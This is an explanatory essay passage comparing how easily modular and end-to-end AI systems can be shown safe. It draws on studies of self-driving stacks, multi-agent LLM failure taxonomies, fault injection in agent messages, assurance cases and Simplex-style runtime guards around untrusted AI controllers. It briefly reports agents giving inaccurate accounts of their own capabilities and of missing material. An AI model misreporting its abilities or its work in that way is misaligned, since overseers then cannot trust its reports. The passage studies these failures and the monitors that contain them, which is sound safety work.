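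For pedestrians, the explanation was different. The improved network lowered Point-RCNN's score from 34.42 to 27.64, even though it was more accurate within 20 metres, the only range tested. Frustum PointNet's score hardly changed for full 3D boxes but fell by about two points for positions on the ground. Wu and colleagues had trained the detectors on pedestrians at every distance, and they suspected that the noisier shapes of the distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the improved network raised both detectors' scores, Point-RCNN's from 30.53 to 34.20. The downstream module had therefore failed to learn from information that was already in its training data.

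The drop for cars is weak evidence, because it is only about one point and Wu and colleagues give a single score for each combination, without the variation between training runs. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is more convincing because it disappeared along with its suspected cause. Whether the second network was an improvement also depends on the test. If they had measured the error in distance, which the first network was trained to minimise, the second might well have looked worse, and there would have been no reason to install it. Sufficiently accurate inputs do help, since Point-RCNN scored 68.06 for cars with perfect disparities.

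### Dependencies that engineers did not know about

Wu and colleagues knew which modules used the disparity network's output, but engineers may not know this in a large system. In *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2013) examined the software design of a future BMW sports utility vehicle. They looked at 94 features for driving dynamics and driver assistance, which engineers had built from 325 smaller functions. They counted a dependency whenever a function in one feature sent data to a function in another.

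Vogelsang and Fuhrmann found 1,451 dependencies, about 17 percent of the 8,742 possible among 94 features. Only nine features had none, and one feature influenced 53 others. The total is probably an undercount, because they left out dependencies between features that merely shared a function or that affected each other through the car's motion.

Four BMW experts, each responsible for between 12 and 46 features, then reviewed a sample of the dependencies. They had not known about 58 percent of them. After looking at the signals involved, they found a good explanation for most of these (48 percent of the sample), but had none for the other 10 percent. The experts said the gaps arose partly because nobody documents a dependency between features that are known to work together. They also said that many features use signals from the same central function, so a feature's developer may not know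 who else relies on it.

The interviews were few, and all came from one department. The paper gives the number of dependencies discussed as 89 in one place and 100 in another. The features were mostly conventional software, and a dependency is not itself a fault, since many features are supposed to exchange data. The study does show how much work inspecting every interacting pair would take. At an hour per dependency, one engineer would need about 36 working weeks, and the experts could have named fewer than half of the sampled pairs from memory.

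Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2018) searched for situations in which driver-assistance features fail when a rule-based arbiter combines them. For example, a rule that always prefers the command to brake would settle a conflict between cruise control and pedestrian protection, but it could be wrong if another car were following closely. Testing each feature separately would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the rule that combines them.

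### Failures in the records of language-model agents

Agents based on language models mostly exchange prose, so there may be no table of signals showing how they depend on each other. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, worked from traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did during a task. Human experts studied 150 traces and listed 14 ways these systems fail, known as MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A language model then applied the list to more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks for building such systems. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

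The 14 failure modes fall into three categories. System design issues, such as violating the task's requirements or not knowing when to stop, made up 44.2 percent of the failures. Inter-agent misalignment, such as ignoring another agent's input, made up 32.3 percent. Task verification failures, where agents did not check a result or checked it badly, made up 23.5 percent. These shares are approximate, and a diagram in the same paper gives 37.2, 31.4 and 31.4 percent.

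MAST's categories are not causes, so they don't show that most failures come from how the agents are combined. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) treat them as causes in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, writing that 79 percent of the failures come from specification and coordination, not from the limits of the models. That figure is close to the sum of MAST's first two categories. Cemri and colleagues measured failure rates between 41 and 87 percent on benchmark tasks, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe these as rates "in production".

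But many of the failures in those categories can occur with a single agent, which can disregard its instructions, repeat a step or carry on after it should have stopped. Even in the misalignment category, some modes describe one agent's behaviour, such as drifting from the task or acting against its own reasoning. Three modes that clearly concern communication account for 10.9 percent of all failures: failing to ask for clarification (6.8 percent), restarting a conversation (2.2 percent) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9 percent).

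A label also doesn't prove that the labelled behaviour caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71 percent of the successful runs and 59 percent of the failed ones, so some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem. With GPT-OSS-120B, nearly every failure mode was more common in the failed runs. Ma and colleagues also found that different models fail in characteristic ways within the same kind of system. When they gave several language models the same final response and the correct answer, the models gave different reasons for the failure.

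The amount of communication also affects the shares. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of the misalignment modes can't occur unless agents talk to each other. On programming tasks where an external rule decided when an agent consulted a stronger model, the agent often ignored the advice. Fewer consultations would mean fewer such failures, but not necessarily more completed tasks.

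Cemri and colleagues, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), say that a model working alone often outperforms a team of agents built on the same model. If so, a weak model can't fully explain the team's worse results. However, the comparison is hard to interpret because agents in a team may also see different information from an agent working alone. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite other researchers who argue that such comparisons can't separate the effects of coordination and information unless both designs have access to the same material.

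*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer taxonomy that deliberately leaves out the general weaknesses of models. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own files, tools and permissions, and could reach the others only by sending messages. Some scenarios gave agents opposing interests, but the failures also appeared when all the agents had the same goal.

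Agents contacted their colleagues mainly when their instructions mentioned that a colleague held the missing material. In one legal task, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent in its directory had the report, but the lead never asked for it. In another case, an agent claimed to have no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Both are interaction faults in a fairly strict sense, since the team had the document or ability it needed and failed to use it. Mistakes like these spread because the other agents accepted them. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked a colleague's factual claim against a source.

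Auditors must read more traces to find rarer failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but only 80.8 percent of the detailed types, while samples of 500 contained 95.4 percent. The last types to appear included agents misreading a tool's output and treating two different answers as equivalent. Because the researchers derived the 26 types from the same runs, these percentages do not measure how many types of failure are missing from the list.

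### Deliberately damaged messages

In fault injection, experimenters introduce a fault deliberately, so they know what went wrong and when, whereas someone reading traces has to infer both. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in more than 29,000 runs in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They intercepted messages between agents but did not alter the models' reasoning or the tools. For comparison, they ran the same tasks with the interceptor passing every message on unchanged.

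The 100 tasks came from three simulated websites (a shop, the administration pages of a shop, and a discussion forum), a set of real programming problems, and a simulated company with office work. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. None of these is among the most capable models available, so the results may not apply to those.

The agents were arranged in three ways. In the sequential workflow, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat workflow is the same, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, one supervisor assigns the task to the worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.

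A message could go wrong at three points: the request to the worker, the observation that a tool or website returned, and the handover of the worker's evidence. In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues either dropped the request or did one of five things to the evidence: removed part of it, altered its content, replaced it with an old message, delayed it past a deadline or dropped it. They tested these six faults and an undamaged condition on 100 tasks with three models, three workflows and three repetitions, for a total of 18,900 runs. Of the 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 reached their target.

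The task failed in 80.2 percent of the runs with a fault. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the fault caused no immediate rejection or stop and the task failed later. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records of how the system handled the fault, 20.7 percent were silent. This rate depended heavily on the type of fault.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
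| Content of the evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the evidence | 10.0% |
| Request dropped | 2.3% |
| Evidence dropped or too late | 0% |

A missing message is easy to notice because an agent is waiting for it, but a shortened one still looks like a message. In one run on the forum, three required pieces of evidence were missing, and the verifier accepted the rest without comment. The final answer was correct, but the scoring program counted the run as a failure because of the missing evidence. Some silent failures are therefore failures to justify the answer, and the share of silent wrong answers could be lower than the share of silent failures. Complete records also cover only about two-thirds of the failures, and the rest might have a different pattern.

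Damage that rarely caused failure in one task could almost always cause it in another. In the flat workflow, altered evidence led to failure in 99.6 percent of runs on the shopping site but only 3.1 percent of runs on programming problems. Missing evidence led to failure in 53.0 percent of the shopping runs and every programming run. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how each task uses the evidence. The programming workflow needs particular items to justify its decision, so removing one makes the run fail. An auditor who tested only one kind of fault could therefore misjudge which task is more vulnerable.

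The experiment measures what happens after a message goes wrong, not how often messages go wrong in practice. In 3,600 further runs, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the underlying network instead, for example by delaying or dropping packets. In 36.0 percent of these runs, they recorded no symptom in the messages the agents received.

### Why the flat workflow survived more faults

Agents in the flat workflow completed 53.0 percent of their tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3 percent in the sequential workflow and 3.2 percent in the hierarchical one. The flat workflow did better because a second path carried an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent, not because it was generally better at coping with faults.

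The flat workflow's advantage depended on where the fault occurred, which confirms this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the evidence at the handover, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of either other workflow. When they altered the evidence instead, the lead was about 42 points. When they dropped the request or the observation, the difference was less than one point, because the worker had not yet produced any evidence to send by the second path. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handover, so the overall lead of 53 percent against 3 percent would have been much smaller with more faults at the earlier points.

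Lost information can also come back through later lookups. On the shop's administration pages, the worker repeatedly looks things up in tables. Zhou and colleagues dropped one observation in each of 110 runs with DeepSeek in the sequential and hierarchical workflows. The worker later received another table in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When they dropped the evidence after the lookups had ended, all 110 matching runs failed, because the worker had no later chance to look and neither workflow had a second copy.

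They also compared changing the workflow with changing the model, using 1,408 cases with a known result for every combination of workflow and model. Switching to the flat workflow rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 percent of the runs that had failed. Switching to another model rescued between 0.2 and 4.5 percent, and these were mostly not the runs that the flat workflow rescued. A plausible reason for the gap is that no model can use evidence that never arrives. The comparison covers only three models, so it does not show that the choice of model hardly matters. The model made a larger difference within the flat workflow, where evidence did arrive. Of the tasks that succeeded without a fault, the share that failed when a fault was present ranged from 36.8 percent for one model to 61.6 percent for another.

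The second path barely reduced silent failures, which an operator relying on error messages would miss. Among runs with complete records, they occurred in 17.6 percent of sequential runs and 16.6 percent of flat ones. Because the flat workflow had far fewer failures overall, silent ones made up 51.6 percent of its failures, compared with 18.6 percent in the sequential workflow.

### Repairs for different faults

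Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in another 1,098 runs. One resends lost requests and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and fetches the evidence again if anything is missing. Of 106 failures without protection, resending and discarding rescued 67.9 percent, and checking the evidence rescued the other 32.1 percent. The two methods rescued entirely different runs, so a system with only one of them would have remained exposed to the faults the other handles. The evidence check added little work because it fetched nothing again when the evidence was complete.

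In a related test of the flat workflow, every run with damaged evidence succeeded even without protection. But in 97.2 percent of these runs, an intermediate agent had accepted incorrect evidence, and only the second path kept the mistake from affecting the result. A module had therefore failed, although the system had not. The evidence check eliminated these mistaken acceptances without changing the success rate, so comparing only final results would have shown no benefit.

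Fetching the evidence again helps only if the new copy is undamaged. When Zhou and colleagues damaged only the first handover in the sequential workflow, using both protections together raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18. When the same fault also damaged the newly fetched evidence, no runs succeeded. The flat workflow still succeeded in all 18 runs under those conditions because it had a second path. When the fault reached that path too, the flat workflow failed in all 18 runs, with or without protection.

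## Is a modular system easier to show safe than a monolithic one?

Zhou and colleagues' agents worked by exchanging messages, so the researchers could damage a message and observe what followed. A monolithic system has no internal messages to intercept, so an auditor can only change its inputs and observe its final outputs. This seems to make a modular system easier to show safe, but not necessarily safer, since a system that is easy to examine can still be more dangerous than one that is hard to examine.

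### What an auditor gains from modules

In a modular system, an auditor can read what passes between modules. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reproduces the labels that the car's sensor systems gave her. The radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, switched between "vehicle" and "other", and then between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the labels kept changing, the tracking software never worked out her path, and the car hit her although it had detected her several seconds earlier. If a single network had turned the sensor data directly into steering commands, investigators would not have had these labels to read.

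However, an interface that people can read usually leaves something out. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) gives the example of an object detector that passes on only a box and a label for each object. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) compare two roads with similar free space ahead. One is a highway with a traffic jam in the right lane. The other has a school bus waiting on the left just after school has finished, and children may step out between parked cars on the right. A planner that received only a map of the free space would treat the two roads alike. Designers can pass on more information, as Waymo does with embeddings, but people can't read embeddings.

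Separate modules can also have separate requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby divide a self-driving car into a perception part, which builds a model of the surroundings, and an action part, which uses the model to decide what to do. Nobody can fully specify the perception part, but engineers can base requirements for the action part on the physics of braking and acceleration. They can also set lesser requirements, such as keeping one metre away from pedestrians, and count the violations. Frequent violations by one car may mean that its sensors are dirty, while frequent violations across the whole fleet may mean that the design or the safety argument is wrong.

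Separate requirements for each module work best when dependencies between modules run in only one direction. In a typical self-driving car, one module predicts what other drivers will do, and then a planner chooses a path. But other drivers react to the car, so a good prediction depends on the plan. According to Ullrich and colleagues, predictions that take the plan into account lead to more aggressive driving than predictions that ignore it. Researchers are therefore linking the two modules in both directions. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that checking the modules separately can then miss problems, because the loop between them may produce bad behaviour even when every value they exchange is permissible.

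If the interfaces are fixed and the new version of a module meets its specification, engineers can repair or update that module without rechecking the whole system. But learned modules rarely have a specification complete enough for this, and Wu and colleagues found that improving one module can make another worse. Engineers therefore have to retest every downstream module, and there may be dozens. Besides tests of the new module, a modular system may also need the full retest that a monolithic system needs after every change.

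Designers can also contain a fault by placing a supervisor between a module and the brakes, but the supervisor is another component that can fail when everything else is working. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that runtime checks, and the actions that follow a failed check, add complexity and can introduce hazards. They also mention that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with emergency responders. A supervisor that stopped a car to prevent a collision could still lead to deaths if the car blocked a fire engine.

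### What a monolithic design avoids

A monolithic system has no internal interfaces, so one part can't send a distance in feet to another that expects metres. Its designers also don't have to choose a separate test for each part, such as the one Wu and colleagues chose for their disparity network. End-to-end training adjusts the whole network towards the final result. Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, told Understanding AI that the company's first pitch in 2017 was about the classical approach, which divides the problem into components and largely engineers them by hand. Wayve rejected that approach and argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

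An assurance case normally divides a large claim into smaller ones, usually following the structure of the system. Engineers might argue separately that a car detects pedestrians, predicts their movements and brakes in time. This is harder with a single network because engineers can't identify the part that brakes for pedestrians, so most of the evidence has to come from tests of the whole car. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone sufficient only for everyday risks. They argue that greater risks also require an understanding of how the system works, which they think is currently infeasible for learned components.

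Their objection applies equally to a neural network inside a modular car. But a modular design may confine the problem to perception, so that engineers can still analyze the planner and the brakes with ordinary methods.

### Eight autopilots on the same tests

Engineers can run only a tiny share of the possible tests, so each test has to represent many others. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined whether a test can do this by running eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four were modular (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) and four were end-to-end (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive).

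In each test, the car has to cross or join the path of another car that has priority. The place where the paths meet is the conflict point. The autopilot can wait, or it can accelerate and go first. Let *x* be the other car's distance from the conflict point and *L* the speed limit, at which it is driving. A third car is standing still at a distance *y* beyond the conflict point. If the autopilot's car needs a time *t* to reach the conflict point, and then a distance *b* to stop, it can safely go first when

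*t* ≤ *x*/*L* and *b* ≤ *y*.

Suppose *t* is 2 seconds, *L* is 14 metres per second and *b* is 12 metres. Going first is then safe only if the other car is at least 28 metres away and the stationary car is at least 12 metres past the conflict point. A test with exactly these distances is the hardest one in which going first is safe. Increasing either distance makes the test easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe.

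Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test implies passing every easier one. A rational autopilot that passes at 28 and 12 metres doesn't need to be tested at 40 and 20, which is easier. The usual practice of concentrating on the hardest cases is justified only if the autopilot is rational, because otherwise it could pass those cases and still fail easier ones. Engineers can look for irrational behaviour without knowing exactly where the hardest test lies, by making a test easier and checking whether the autopilot still passes.

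The table gives the share of tests in which an autopilot failed. A boundary failure happens near the point where the autopilot should switch from waiting to going, usually because the autopilot overestimates its ability to go before the other car. An irrational safety failure happens when an autopilot passes a hard test and then fails an easier one. "Outright" means that the autopilot failed every test from a given starting position and speed, either by behaving unsafely or by not completing the manoeuvre.

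| Autopilot | Boundary, merging | Boundary, lane change | Boundary, yield signs | Boundary, traffic lights | Irrational safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware (modular) | 18.0% | Outright | 61.2% | 16.7% | None |
| Carla (modular) | 9.0% | 17.5%, and outright from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | Outright from 2 of 4 starts | None |
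| LGSVL (modular) | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Outright | None |
| InterFuser (end-to-end) | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% (merging), 3.8% (lane change) |
| MILE (end-to-end) | 9.5% | Outright | 60.3% | 16.0% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 6.8% | Outright | 71.5% | Outright | 4.2% (merging) |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | 2.5% | Outright | Outright | Outright | 4.9% (merging) |

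All eight autopilots had boundary failures. These were most common at intersections with yield signs, where they occurred in roughly half to three-quarters of tests for every autopilot except LMDrive, which failed there outright. Li and colleagues suggest that switching from waiting to going is a rare situation that requires very precise calculation. They write that every autopilot had these failures in at least two types of scenario, but their results show only one for LMDrive.

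Irrational safety failures are rarer but harder to guard against, because they can occur in situations that look easy. All four end-to-end autopilots had them, but Apollo was the only modular one that did. These counts may understate the difference, because an autopilot that fails every test in a scenario never passes a harder test and so can't fail irrationally there. If we exclude scenarios that an autopilot failed from every start, the end-to-end autopilots had irrational safety failures in five of ten combinations of autopilot and scenario, and the modular ones in one of fourteen.

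The modular autopilots did not drive better in every respect. LGSVL had boundary failures in 31.5 percent of its merging tests, while no end-to-end autopilot exceeded 9.5 percent. Apollo was irrationally cautious in 12.7 percent of its merging tests, waiting when it could safely have gone.

An irrelevant detail can change the behaviour of an end-to-end system such as LMDrive. In a test by Li and colleagues, LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second car behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass, even though the second car did not affect whether it could merge ahead of the first. A network without internal interfaces can therefore still combine information in unwanted ways.

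### When starting halfway changes the result

Testers also assume that a successful test covers the situations the car passes through during the test. Li and colleagues call an autopilot determinate if it continues as it did in the original test when a new test starts from one of those situations. A determinate autopilot may still choose among different manoeuvres, as long as it carries out each one consistently.

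In one test, Carla's car started at 5 metres per second, 11.05 metres from the conflict point, with the other car 27.6 metres away. It accelerated and crossed safely. After 2.7 metres it was moving at 6.3 metres per second, and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly that situation, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the other car.

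Braking had the same problem. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started at that speed than when it had slowed to it from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. Modular design gave almost no advantage here, since none of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating and only LGSVL was determinate when braking.

Engineers could make a conventional braking program determinate. If a car always brakes at a constant rate *a*, its speed after a distance *s* is √(*v*² − 2*as*), where *v* is its initial speed, and a car that starts again from any point on this curve follows the same curve. A planner that went first only when *t* ≤ *x*/*L* and *b* ≤ *y* would be rational, provided it received correct distances and the car carried out the manoeuvre, since larger values of *x* and *y* can't make either condition false. Li and colleagues find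 it difficult to imagine how designers could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system. Their results also show that a modular system has these properties only if designers build them into its modules.

The comparison covers eight open systems in four types of scenario, all simulated. The outright failures come from four starting situations for the modular autopilots and two for the end-to-end ones. The systems also differ in many ways besides their number of modules, including their training and developers. The commercial systems of Wayve and Tesla might behave differently. The study is therefore good evidence that testers can't assume an autopilot is rational, but weaker evidence that end-to-end design makes it irrational.

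### One agent or several?

For language-model systems, the closest comparison is between a single agent and a team of agents, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) makes for several kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final component combines their results, while in a centralised team they work under an orchestrator.

The paper defines two measures of error amplification. The task-level factor is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and it ranged from about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent failed in 40 percent of tasks, a factor of 1.2 would mean the team failed in 48 percent. The trace-level factor is an estimate, based on the agents' records, of how much extra computing work their coordination failures cause. By both measures, teams with some way of checking results contained errors better than independent teams.

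*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes much larger factors from earlier research, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are probably trace-level figures, because the task-level factor is so small. They don't mean that a team without an orchestrator gives wrong answers 17 times as often as a single agent. That would be possible only if the single agent failed in less than 6 percent of tasks, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

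A theorem in the same paper helps explain why an orchestrator might limit errors. Suppose *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, their errors are independent, and any surviving error ruins the result. As in a chain of modules, the team's chance of failure is at most the sum of the agents' chances, *np*, so the amplification factor is at most *n*. If an orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*). Five agents could fail up to five times as often as one, but only up to 1.5 times as often if the orchestrator caught 70 percent of their errors. Under these assumptions, a factor of 17.2 in the failure rate would require at least 18 agents.

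Accuracy comparisons depend heavily on how much computing each design may use. According to *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), Anthropic reported that a research system with an orchestrator scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on an internal test, but the system used roughly 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). In a study by Tran and Kiela, cited in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), all designs had the same total budget of thinking tokens, and a single agent did as well as several kinds of team, or better. Such a comparison shows which design makes the best use of a fixed budget, but not whether a team's usual, larger token use is worthwhile, which *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* examines.

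*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, a pilot study of sales tax across borders, uses an orchestrator with only one worker as an unusual control. Comparing this arrangement with a single agent without an orchestrator isolates the effect of adding the orchestrator, and comparing it with an orchestrator that has more workers isolates the effect of dividing the task. Comparing one agent directly with a full team mixes the two effects. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) adds another useful control by giving a single model a private checklist of roles. If that model does as well as a team, the roles may matter more than having separate agents.

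None of these comparisons measures how easy a system is to show safe. Even if a team of agents is only as accurate as a single agent, it gives an auditor messages to read and places to install checks, such as the evidence check that Zhou and colleagues tested. But it also adds the communication failures that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded. A single agent is still easier to inspect than an end-to-end driving network, because it leaves a record of the tools it used and the text it wrote. An auditor might reasonably prefer a single agent for a task it can handle alone, and a team when a separate check catches important errors.

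### How companies argue that end-to-end driving is safe

An assurance case doesn't have to follow the structure of the software. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) divided the case for Wayve's end-to-end system by stage of development. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, in which engineers must also record reasons a claim might be false and either answer them or accept the risk. One member of the team works for Wayve.

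The case begins with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, then replaces it with the more concrete claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. A side claim is that the requirements are complete and correct. The argument then splits into three phases: setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. These phases contain 15 stages, such as planning the tests or handling incidents. For each stage, the engineers assess the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and the quality of the evidence for each. This gives ten parts per stage, so a full case has at least 150.

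Chen and colleagues published three portions of the case. One covers the materials used in setting requirements, including the data for training and testing. Another covers the people who run the tests. For example, to support the claim that the test manager is suitable, the engineers supply a résumé and a report that checks the person's qualifications and experience. The third covers methods for monitoring the cars on the road.

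This kind of case can reveal that nobody was responsible for checking the training data, or that an unqualified person approved a test. It can't by itself establish how the network will respond when a child steps out from behind a bus. The complete case should also include test results, but the published parts cover the process around the network more than its driving. The case depends heavily on the side claim. If the requirements omit some danger, the car may be unsafe even if every other part of the case is sound.

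Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes a safety case as an explanation of the system, the methods used to develop it, the measures used to validate it and the actual results. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced that Waymo was publishing the criteria it uses to decide when a system is ready. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that the company had relied on statistics to show that its cars were safer than human drivers, and began to explain its design in more detail after several of the cars had killed pets. The public evidently still had questions about individual accidents despite the good statistics.

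### A learned driver inside independent checks

Several companies now combine a large learned driver with separate checks. Waymo (2026) calls the layer that checks its driver's proposed paths a non-negotiable part of the design. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president for onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a machine in the physical world can't refresh and try again. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. NVIDIA has also announced a system that combines modular components with end-to-end models. These promotional pages show what the companies offer, but not how often the checks catch a mistake.

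An auditor may be able to show that a hybrid design is safe without explaining how its learned driver works. In their position paper on systems engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and place external guards around them. They want engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". If a guard reliably blocks every dangerous action, the auditor can concentrate on the guard, and it matters much less whether the driver is modular or monolithic.

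Such a guard is feasible when it can work without AI. If a drone is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible. For example, a shuttle bus on its own isolated track needs much less sophisticated perception than one that shares the road with pedestrians.

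A car on ordinary streets is a harder case, because the guard also has to know what is around the car. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements. If the guard uses the learned driver's own model of the surroundings, engineers can verify the guard's rules, but neither the guard nor the driver will detect a pedestrian missing from that model. If the guard uses simple sensors and emergency braking, engineers can verify much more of it, but it may brake too late, too hard or for no reason. This guard also addresses only some dangers. One study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, many of which are not forward collisions.

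They therefore favour layered safety systems. If the learned driver correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a simple emergency system would detect only an obstacle and brake hard. A second AI-based safety system, placed between the two, could treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early enough that the emergency system would not have to act. Nuclear power stations similarly use one system to run the plant, another to keep it within safe limits and a third to shut it down. Only the shutdown system has to provide the final guarantee, while the other two make shutdowns rare enough to be tolerable.

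External guards are harder to design for language-model systems with open-ended tasks. An ordinary program can check some results that only an AI could have produced, for example by looking for clashes in a proposed timetable. But Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correctness is hard to specify or check for much office work. A guard for such work would need AI of its own, so the safety argument could no longer rest on a small, well-understood component.

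### Can the driving record carry the argument?

The opposing view is that results matter more than design. If a car injures far fewer people than human drivers do, a passenger may not care whether anyone can explain its network. Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had driven over 100 million miles without a human driver, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. By August 2026 the total had reached 200 million miles. Records like this include faults that no engineer thought to list, as well as interactions between modules and failures of the guard.

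How much the miles driven can show depends on the danger in question. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, *m* miles without any failure show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*m* per mile. So even 200 million miles without a particular kind of failure would show only that it happens less than about 1.5 times per 100 million miles. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating safety statistically would take over 11 billion miles. Detecting a large difference in a fairly common outcome takes far fewer miles than detecting a small difference in deaths, so Waymo's comparison of serious injuries can be informative long before 11 billion miles.

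Li and colleagues consider 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour the appropriate standard for autonomous driving, or one failure in 100 million hours. At an average of 20 miles per hour, driving 200 million miles takes 10 million hours, a tenth of that. No fleet has driven long enough to confirm such a rate directly. Li and colleagues also argue that distance is a poor measure of difficulty. A car can follow another along a highway for many miles with a very simple policy, and it can get through a junction without checking for other traffic if that traffic happens to be far enough away. They would rather count the conflicts a car has faced and record how each one ended.

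A driving record is also direct evidence only about the software version that produced it. After an update to a large shared network, the old miles are strong evidence about the new version only if there is some reason to think it behaves similarly. A modular design can provide that reason only when the effects of the change stay within the changed module. In a hybrid car, the record reflects the combined performance of the learned driver and its checks. An auditor would need to know how often the checks intervened to tell whether the learned driver rarely made dangerous mistakes or the checks were constantly preventing accidents.

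## How can a supervisor that switches to a safe fallback be verified?

If independent checks surround a learned driver, most of the safety argument depends on those checks, so an auditor needs evidence that they will act in time. The standard design for such checks is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Lui Sha and colleagues first proposed it in the 1990s to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems.

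A Simplex system repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors measure its state, meaning all the quantities that affect its future motion, such as position and speed. The supervisor, called the decision module, uses the state to choose which controller's command takes effect. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for designs like this, in which a check during operation makes up for a proof they could not complete beforehand.

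This approach requires no proof about the untrusted controller. But the supervisor must switch to the fallback before the system is visibly in trouble, because physical systems have inertia. For example, a car driving at motorway speed towards a wall one metre away will crash whatever the fallback does.

### What has to be proved

A state is recoverable if the fallback could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues define the recoverable region *R* as the largest set of safe states for which a system in *R* that follows the fallback's command is still in *R* one step later. A system that starts in *R* and keeps following the fallback therefore never leaves *R*.

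The supervisor checks the state only once per period, so its rule must cover the time until the next check. It may leave the untrusted controller in charge only if every state the system could reach by then, under any command the controller might give, is in *R*. Otherwise it must switch immediately.

The proof is by induction over the checks. Suppose the system is in *R* at one check. If the supervisor switches, the fallback starts from a recoverable state. If it doesn't switch, the rule guarantees that the system is still in *R* at the next check. A system that starts in *R* therefore never leaves it. Because the argument covers every possible command, it remains valid if engineers retrain or replace the neural network.

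An auditor then has to check that the fallback keeps the system in *R*, which depends on the physics of the machine; that the supervisor's calculation includes every state the system could reach; and that the supervisor's code implements that calculation correctly.

### A robot that approaches a wall

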